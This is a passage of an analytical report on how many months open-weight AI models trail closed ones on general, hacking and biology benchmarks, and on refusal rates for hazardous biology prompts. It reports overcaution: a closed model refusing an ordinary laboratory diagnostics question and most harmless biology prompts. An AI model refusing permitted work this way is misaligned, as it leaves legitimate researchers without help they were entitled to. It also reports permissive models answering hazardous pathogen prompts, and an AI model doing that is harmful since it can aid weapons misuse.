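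The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. If GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share one benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 share another, the method can place all three on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

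Because the ECI gives each model a single score, a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at biology can score the same as one with the opposite profile. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Opus 4's score rose by five points between October 2025 and May 2026, although the model had not changed. By May, Epoch AI was also giving one score to all settings of a model, where it had previously scored short and long reasoning separately. Five points is large compared with the gaps the index is supposed to measure, so comparing scores from different editions is unsafe.

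### Three months, then four

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

An interval that reaches zero is plausible because the gap had sometimes closed. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored level on the index with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and no closed model pulled ahead until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI also thought the gap in October 2025 was smaller than it looked, because it did not yet have enough test results to score two recent open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

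Epoch AI changed its calculation for its next estimate, published in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time between those two dates, and the published figure is the average of these lags.

To decide what "significantly better" means, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index to each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

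The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind. Four months is well inside the October interval, and the two figures were calculated differently. The 5% rule is also lenient, since a model can count as level while losing 19 of 20 comparisons. It is most lenient for models with few test results, because their scores vary most from one refit to the next.

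The date from which the 2026 method counts matters even more to a forecaster. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January and leads until a clearly better one replaces it on 1 May, and an open-weight model matches the first one on 1 July. The lag is six months if counted from the matched model's release, but two months if counted from the last day that model was still the best. The shorter figure is a reasonable measure of how far open-weight models are behind the leaders, but a forecaster who starts from Opus 4's release date to predict when an open-weight model will match it needs the longer one.

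The score gap also suggests that four months is too short for that purpose. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In October 2025 the time and score measures agreed much better. The gap was then 7 points, similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart.

### Longer lags on private tests and long tasks

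The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in December 2025 that the lag depended on the test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used other organisations' data to measure how long an open model took to equal or beat each leading closed model's score. The lag was about four months on the Artificial Analysis index, which then combined tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual tasks. It was about eight months on METR's measure of task length, which AISI called an upper bound on the lag.

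AISI's charts also show that the lags for individual closed models varied widely around the average, from 4.3 to 18.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI found that the lag narrowed during the year and a half before R1 came out in January 2025. After that, the size of the gap depended on which tests were used.

The 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, which found the gap smallest around the release of R1, showed a similar split. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. About 110 crossings were usable. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

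The widening gap since R1 fits the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. The lag grows if open-weight models improve slowly for a few months while closed models keep advancing.

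CAISI measured a lag of six months the following summer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's results also show that the comparison depends strongly on the choice of test. The table gives scores on two public tests and one private test that CAISI built.

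| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8, which is newer than the models CAISI matched it to overall. But strong models now score too close to the top of that test for it to distinguish them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

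The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) puts the lag at less than one year. That range is consistent with every average here but too broad to help choose between them. One of the newest estimates, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), shows that the lag also depends on the developer. It counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. In early December 2026, it put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The shorter figure is the better one for forecasting the first match.

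### Hacking, measured repeatedly

Nobody has published a comparable series of lags for biology. The closest substitute is the lag in hacking, which government evaluators have measured several times. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

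The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises in a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The results of the two kinds of test differed more for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which equalled Opus 4.5, then five months old, on the short tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the main network exercise. Sonnet 4.5 was then seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking.

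AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. CAISI's separate hacking tests also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives no lag in months, and its results show why a single figure would be hard to settle on. In the 32-step network exercise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

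According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that exercise, a result AISI had reported in April. K3 was about three months behind if a single success counts as a match, but it had not caught up if a match requires succeeding as reliably as the best closed models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it in 20 cases on average. K3's overall hacking score was based only on that test, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

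In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and evaluators again disagreed about the lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that it had strong cyber abilities of the kind Mythos Preview had introduced. That would make the lag about four months. However, they work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and a model can have the same kind of abilities as Mythos Preview without matching its scores. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI for hacking and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

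Part of the difference may come from the end date used to calculate the lag. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the same result in *The Epoch Brief* as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If the calculation also ran to October, the lag on the day of GLM-5.3's release would have been only four or five months. There are also two possible release dates, because Z.ai announced the model two weeks before it planned to publish the weights (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Only the later date is useful for forecasting when anyone could download the model.

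The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. With a six-month lag, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can if the doubling time is eight months, and about 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months.

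### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a match. Epoch AI's stricter rule adds two months to its 2026 estimate on the same data. The definition matters even more for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about 16 months after GPT-4 but only about one month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ECI score it equalled.

The difference between public and private tests is probably the most important one for biology. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train a model on similar questions until its scores rise. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this, and says its own estimate of the lag may be too low as a result. The longer lags on private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis support this, as does GLM-5.2's result on PortBench.

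Private tests, however, can exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the analysis counted as private, and this may have raised the scores of closed models. Neither problem explains the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

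AISI offered two explanations for the eight-month lag on METR's tasks. Developers trailing the leaders may train more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long tasks. METR's tasks are private and often long, so the lag on them fits either explanation. The hacking results are better evidence that length matters. AISI ran both the short tasks and the longer network exercises itself, and GLM-5.2 was further behind on the latter.

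The lag may also differ between abilities because of how open-weight developers train their models. The Decoder suggested that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, might explain why K3 was so far behind at developing exploits. Distillation can pass on only what the closed model produces, and closed developers try to block the most dangerous answers. If so, the filters on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent would slow down imitators as well as misusers, and the lag would be longer in biology than in general ability. This is conjecture, since Moonshot AI may simply have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

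Averages also leave out closed models that no open model has equalled yet, such as those marked separately in AISI's 2025 charts. In July 2026 AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict when open-weight models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. None of the lags above covers closed models' more recent advances. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

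Unreleased closed models are missing too. Neither omission matters much for projections about Opus 4 and Agent, because both systems were public and, by 2026, old enough that averages no longer had to exclude models of their generation.

### The projected dates, recomputed

The table adds the new lags to the release dates of the two reference systems, in the same way as the projections from 2025.

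| Measurement | Lag | Match for Opus 4 | Match for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 | 3 months | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| ECI, January to May 2026, strictly higher score | 6 months | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, public tests | 4–6 months | September–November 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
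| 17-benchmark analysis, private tests | 8–10 months | January–March 2026 | March–May 2026 |
| METR tasks, upper bound | 8 months | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | November 2025–March 2026 | January–May 2026 |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | September–December 2025 | November 2025–February 2026 |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | November–December 2025 | January–February 2026 |

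The three main estimates of the lag available in mid-2025 implied that open-weight models would match Opus 4 between September 2025 and September 2026. The dates implied by the new measurements span seven months and exclude the later half of that range, unless the lag in biology is unusually long. All of them are earlier than the date implied by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of a one-year lag.

The dates are still less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months is for the average lag, and the lag for a single model can easily fall outside it. AISI's individual lags varied by a factor of four on a single index. The lags also measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. When Anthropic released Opus 4, o3 already scored higher on the ECI, so an open-weight model could match Opus 4's general ability sooner than an average lag implies.

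The projection for biology should probably give most weight to the private-test lag of eight to ten months. Several of the relevant biology tests, including OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, use unpublished material, so a developer cannot raise its score by training on the questions. Agent's main advantage was finding and combining sources over many steps, and open-weight models have tended to be further behind on long tasks. The hacking lags are a weaker guide because AISI cautions against using its results to draw inferences about other capabilities, and because Z.ai may have worked harder on hacking than any open-weight developer has on virology.

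The gpt-oss study suggested a lag of about four months on some biology tests, but a lag of eight months or more is still plausible on tests where the strengthened model scored below o3.

All the dates in the table had passed by the end of May 2026. A lag of just under one year, the longest that Bengio and colleagues' estimate allows, would have ended by mid-July. From then on, evaluators could check the projections by giving open-weight models the biology tests used on the 2025 systems.

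## 2026: comparing open-weight models with the 2025 systems

Open-weight models passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability within about two months of its release, and passed the nearest equivalents of ChatGPT Agent in January and April 2026. The evidence in biology is less complete. The clearest match came in July 2026, a year after Agent's launch, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored above o3 and GPT-5 on four biology tests.

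### General ability

Epoch AI publishes an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score for each model, with an uncertainty interval. The scores below come from a single edition of the index, so they can be compared.

| Model | Access | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | closed | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 22 May 2025 | 143.4 | 140.4–150.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open-weight | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
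| Qwen3-235B Thinking | open-weight | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out 64 days after Anthropic's Opus 4 and scored 2.4 points higher. Open-weight models had therefore matched Opus 4 on general ability by 25 July 2025. By a looser standard, they matched it earlier, because R1-0528 came out six days after Opus 4 and scored 1.2 points lower, well within both models' intervals.

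Counting any overlap as a match is probably too generous, though. Most of the intervals extend about three points below the score and six to eight points above it. This pattern suggests that re-estimating the index tends to move all the models' scores up or down together. If so, the order of two models is more certain than their overlapping intervals imply.

o3 scored 3.9 points higher than Opus 4, yet only Opus 4 got stricter safeguards. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had left under its ordinary safeguards, was just 1.3 points below Opus 4. Nobody could have used the ECI to work out which of these models a company would restrict, so passing Opus 4 on the index is weak evidence of matching it in biology.

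The nearest stand-ins for ChatGPT Agent are o3, from the same model family, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released three weeks after Agent. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 about six months after Agent's launch, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 about nine months after the launch. GPT-5 is the more cautious stand-in because Agent's tools made it more capable than o3 on some tasks.

Closed models had improved a lot by then. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. Kimi K2.6 was still behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025 that scored 153.5.

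### Biology scores for open-weight models

Few of the organisations that test open-weight models have published biology results. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines five risks, none of them biological.

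SecureBio publishes its test results for models from nine companies on a dashboard called Trends in Biology. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines biology tests in the same way as the ECI combines general ones. This kind of index is the natural measure for these projections, but SecureBio's announcement doesn't include scores for individual open-weight models.

The most useful published comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which came out in November with the company's first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models three times each on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, without web access or other tools. The table compares some of its results with the scores SecureBio had measured for closed models.

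| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), text questions only | 44.8% | 46.0% | not given | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

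Kimi K3 scored above both o3 and GPT-5 on all four tests, but its lead is clear only in molecular biology, where it was ten points ahead of o3. On World-Class Biology it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and on human pathogens it beat o3 by less than two. These tests have between 96 and 200 questions, so chance alone can move a score by several points. It is therefore fair to describe Kimi K3 as level with o3 and GPT-5 outside molecular biology.

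The two sets of scores also come from different testers. Reflection AI used newer releases of some tests than SecureBio had used in 2025. For World-Class Biology, where models write out their answers, a panel of three open-weight models marked the answers, and all three were also taking the test. Reflection AI also had an interest in high scores for rival models, because it justified releasing Beam by arguing that the model added little to what existing open-weight models could do. None of this makes the scores wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

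The VCT result looks more solid. SecureBio revised the test in 2026 to make shortcuts harder to use, and Reflection AI used the revised version, which does not seem to be easier than the original. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 61% on both versions (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026), and human experts averaged 21% to 23% on both. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that o3 did about twice as well as experts on the text questions. GLM-5.2 did 2.7 times as well as experts.

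Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and also scored 50.5% on the text questions. An open-weight model had therefore matched o3 and GPT-5 on this test by 20 April 2026. An earlier one may have done so first, because Reflection AI did not test Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or most other open-weight models from the preceding months.

The date is firmer on World-Class Biology. Kimi K3 was the only one of the 13 models to score above o3, and the runner-up, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 43.4%. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company has published them.

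### What the text questions leave out

A model that reads only text can attempt 107 of the 279 questions in the revised VCT. The other 172 need an image. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the model as having native vision, which means it could take the whole test. But Reflection AI gave every model only the text questions, so its results do not show how well Kimi K3 interprets a photograph of a failed experiment.

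There is also little evidence on Agent's particular strengths. Agent completed one of SecureBio's DNA design tasks perfectly in nearly every run. When Reflection AI gave 13 models this task, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T succeeded in every attempt, and 11 of the 13 solved each of the ten problems at least once. Open-weight models have matched Agent on that task, but it is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

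SecureBio compared Agent and o3 in a search-based test, but no one has published a repeat of that test using a 2026 open-weight model with a browser. The latest public scores for open-weight models on OpenAI's private troubleshooting tests appear to be from the August 2025 gpt-oss study.

A small study in Reflection AI's report most closely repeats Anthropic's planning trial. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounted for most of that difference.

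Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The study cannot establish that, because it had no control group working without a model. Its results also can't be compared with the 2.53-fold uplift that Anthropic measured for Opus 4, because the participants, time limit and marking scheme differed.

### Opus 4's refusal-corrected scores

Opus 4 is harder to compare than o3 or GPT-5 because it refuses many of the test questions. Its results in SecureBio's tests are therefore refusal-corrected:

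refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ questions the model answered

A raw score divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so every refusal counts as a wrong answer. The corrected score is in principle better for these projections, because the aim is to find out what a closed model can do, and users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals. As SecureBio explains in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a corrected score does not describe the help users get from a closed model with its safeguards on.

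SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Opus 4 outscored it on human pathogens and molecular biology, but had refused more than 90% of the human pathogens test and more than half of the molecular biology test. On human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and the best open-weight model scored 61%, so Opus 4's higher score, taken at face value, would mean that no open-weight model has yet matched it on this test.

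That reading is probably wrong, because a model that answers few questions may be answering the easier ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of a test's 50 easier questions right and 40% of its 50 harder ones, for an overall score of 60%. If it refuses 90 questions and the ten it answers are all easier ones, its refusal-corrected score will be about 80%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

The corrected score could also understate what the model knows, if the safeguards block the questions it knows most about. With so few answers, the full score could have been very different from the corrected one. For example, a model that answers ten questions out of 100 and gets seven right has a refusal-corrected score of 70%, but it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97% if it had answered all of them.

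The VCT gives a better idea of where Opus 4 stood. GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the full test was the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested by April 2026, so Opus 4 must have scored lower. Three weeks after Opus 4 came out, Ho and Berg treated o3's score as the best on record, which suggests that Opus 4 was behind o3 as well. A model that trailed o3 in practical virology would be unlikely to outdo the much newer GPT-5.5 on dangerous human viruses, so a selection effect is the more likely explanation.

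If Opus 4 does no better than o3 on the VCT, Kimi K2.6 had matched it on the text questions by April 2026, 11 months after Opus 4's release. The published scores don't show whether any open-weight model has matched Opus 4 on human pathogens or molecular biology.

### How often open-weight models refuse

Adler's 2025 warning concerned a downloadable model as capable as Opus 4 but with few guardrails, so both refusals and test scores matter to his forecast. SecureBio measures refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts wrote by hand. A model should refuse the 398 that ask for hazardous information when they come from the general public, and answer the 144 about harmless biology.

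Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on 52 models in the first half of 2026. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts.

| Model | Access | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 73.4% |
| o3 | closed | 73.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open-weight | 5.6% |

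Opus 4 refused just over 90%, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less than 30%. Both open-weight models scored above 50% on the VCT's text questions. By those two measures, a model of the kind Adler described was available by April 2026.

Some developers have since done better. Reflection AI reported in November that Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the hazardous prompts and Beam 64.6%. But it measured 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 14 points more than Marshall and colleagues had found on the same prompts. The two teams used different models to judge what counted as a refusal, so part of the apparent progress may come from that difference. The other models in Reflection AI's comparison refused no more than 35.9%.

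One permissive model is enough to undo much of the benefit of safeguards on the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in most attempts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues counted answers that gave the substance of what was requested, whether or not they were correct, so these totals measure access to information, not uplift. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little security if equally capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

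Developers of closed models can change their safeguards after release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74% within weeks, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, will keep its current low refusal rate.

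Strict safeguards push some legitimate users towards open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts in late October 2026, and 56.7% a week later after Anthropic adjusted its filters. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) put one question about a laboratory method for diagnosing infections to several models. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on their highest settings, 85% each, and Claude Opus 5 75%. One question is not enough to rank the models, but the results show how a researcher might come to prefer a weaker model that answers.

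### Scoring the 2025 projections

The projections added a lag of 4, 12 or 16 months to the release dates of Opus 4 and Agent. In the table, a projection is "late" if the match came before the projected date and "early" if it came after.

For general ability, an open-weight model matches a 2025 system when it has a higher ECI score, with o3 and GPT-5 used as proxies for Agent. For biology, the match with Opus 4 is dated to April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 matched o3 on the text questions of the VCT. The match with Agent is dated to late July 2026, by which time one open-weight model had scored above o3 and GPT-5 on all four tests.

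| Projection | Projected date | General ability | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 4 months | September 2025 | late by at least 2 months | untestable |
| Opus 4, 12 months | May 2026 | late by at least 10 months | late by at least 1 month |
| Opus 4, 16 months | September 2026 | late by at least 14 months | late by at least 5 months |
| Agent, 4 months | November 2025 | early by 2 to 5 months | early by about 8 months |
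| Agent, 12 months | July 2026 | late by 3 to 6 months | right |
| Agent, 16 months | November 2026 | late by 7 to 10 months | late by about 4 months |

The four-month lag gave the most accurate forecasts of general ability, but it was still too long for Opus 4 because Opus 4 was not the most capable closed model when it came out. The four-month projection for Opus 4 cannot be tested in biology because no published VCT score shows what the open-weight models of September 2025 could do.

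The 12-month lag was right for Agent in biology, though partly by luck. The result depends on World-Class Biology, the last of the four tests on which an open-weight model caught up. On the VCT's text questions alone, an open-weight model matched Agent's stand-ins within nine months of Agent's launch. That agrees with the eight-to-ten-month lags of open-weight models on private tests of other subjects. Neither result covers Agent's ability to search, so a stricter definition of a match that included search would leave all three Agent projections untestable.

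Traders on Manifold had given a 74% chance that open models would remain at least a year behind. They were wrong on the ECI, where open-weight models passed o3 after about nine months and GPT-5 after eight and a half. They were close on World-Class Biology, where open-weight models took 15 months to pass o3 and just under 12 to pass GPT-5.

A lag of about a year implied that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card would match Opus 4 by May 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. A model of that size fits on a high-end consumer card when compressed. If a downloadable version performs as well as the hosted one, the projection was probably about right or slightly late for general ability.

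Test scores cannot settle forecasts about what people would be able to do, such as the late-2025 date in *AI and Biological Risk* or Carlini's question on Manifold. A high VCT score does not show whether novices could use the help. The 2028 and 2029 dates from the argument over *AI 2027* are still in the future.

### Projecting from the closed models of 2026

The same method gives dates for newer closed models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is a useful check on the method because seven months have passed since then. By November, Kimi K3 was three points ahead of GPT-5.5 in molecular biology, but the best open-weight models were still almost four points behind on human pathogens and five behind on World-Class Biology.

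GPT-5.5's VCT score of 52.0% is for the full test, so the comparison needs an adjustment. o3 scored about three points higher on the text questions than on the full test, and GPT-5 scored about five points higher. If GPT-5.5 gains as much, it would score 55% to 57% on text, about the same as GLM-5.2, which came out two months later. Overall, open-weight models had caught up with GPT-5.5 in some areas of biology and not in others. A four-month lag would have had them matching GPT-5.5 in August, so it was too short for at least two of the four tests.

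GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored about 61% on the full VCT. The same adjustment gives it 64% to 66% on the text questions, eight or nine points more than GLM-5.2. The table shows projections of when open-weight models will match each of these scores.

| Lag | Precedent | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | ECI average in 2026 | August 2026 | March 2027 |
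| 8–10 months | private tests of other subjects | December 2026–February 2027 | July–September 2027 |
| 12 months | longest lag that the VCT text scores allow for o3 | April 2027 | November 2027 |

The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra may be about two months too late, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well on the VCT and was already available in September. The lag runs from the first closed model to reach a given level, so a forecast about that level rather than one company's model should start from Opus 5.5. A lag of eight to ten months then ends between May and July 2027. Mid-2027 is a reasonable central estimate, with a range from January to November.

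Recent open-weight releases suggest that the match could come later than that. In Reflection AI's comparison, no model released after June 2026 beat GLM-5.2 on the VCT's text questions. Its successor, GLM-5.3, and Beam each scored no more than 52%. This could be chance, since there are only 107 questions, or developers may be improving their models mainly in coding and other commercial skills.

The gap also looks wider when a model has to work with data and tools. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical studies published after their training ended. When given the data, closed models passed an average of 89% of the tasks and open-weight models 70%. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, passed 81%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 95%. The tasks are ordinary research and do not measure hazard, but they resemble the long, tool-based work that distinguished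 Agent from o3.

Other results point to a shorter lag. On a general biology benchmark run by the testing firm Vals AI, Kimi K3 failed 74 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from the same month, failed 78. But Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so the closed model may know more than its result suggests.

Filtering hazardous biology out of training data could still delay all these dates, but Reflection AI has not yet done much of this. It removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data and plans filters for individual harms in later models.

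## 2026: laboratory trials and what matching a test score says about danger

By April 2026 anyone could download a model that probably equalled Claude Opus 4 on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Whether that model poses the danger that Opus 4's safeguards were meant to prevent depends on what novices can do with help of this quality. Researchers published the first large trials measuring this in 2026.

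### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025, soon after the release of Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a number on the danger. He imagined that developers released open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons, while closed models of the same ability had good safeguards. He guessed that the releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years they would kill nobody, because the figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster:

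expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt assumed a pandemic like COVID-19, which he counted as killing about 30 million people, and put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year, and pandemics of that size would need a chance of about 0.33% to give 100,000. Deadlier outbreaks may explain part of the difference, since he thought that death tolls had a small chance of being much higher and that one publicised attack could inspire others. He called the estimate quite uncertain, mostly because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Righetti's estimate for GovAI implies a larger added chance, a little under 1% a year.

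Greenblatt still argued that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against such releases. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which he thought exceeded the ordinary benefits of open weights. But he also put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open-weight models help researchers outside the leading companies study how to keep AI under control, because they can retrain and inspect the models. Freely available models also let the public see what AI can do.

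The argument depends heavily on the takeover estimate. By a rough calculation, twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, so a year of releases would make up for 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000. An increase of the same size would double the damage, and Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights also help outsiders make AI more powerful. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the argument is almost entirely a matter of judgement. He did not campaign for the releases, and thought a company that released a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. His view would change once models could speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or accelerate the development of new biological weapons.

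The estimate applies only to models that help amateurs significantly. When Greenblatt wrote, the laboratory evidence on whether models do so came from a few tiny studies. Anthropic had run one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. Anthropic found no benefit from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

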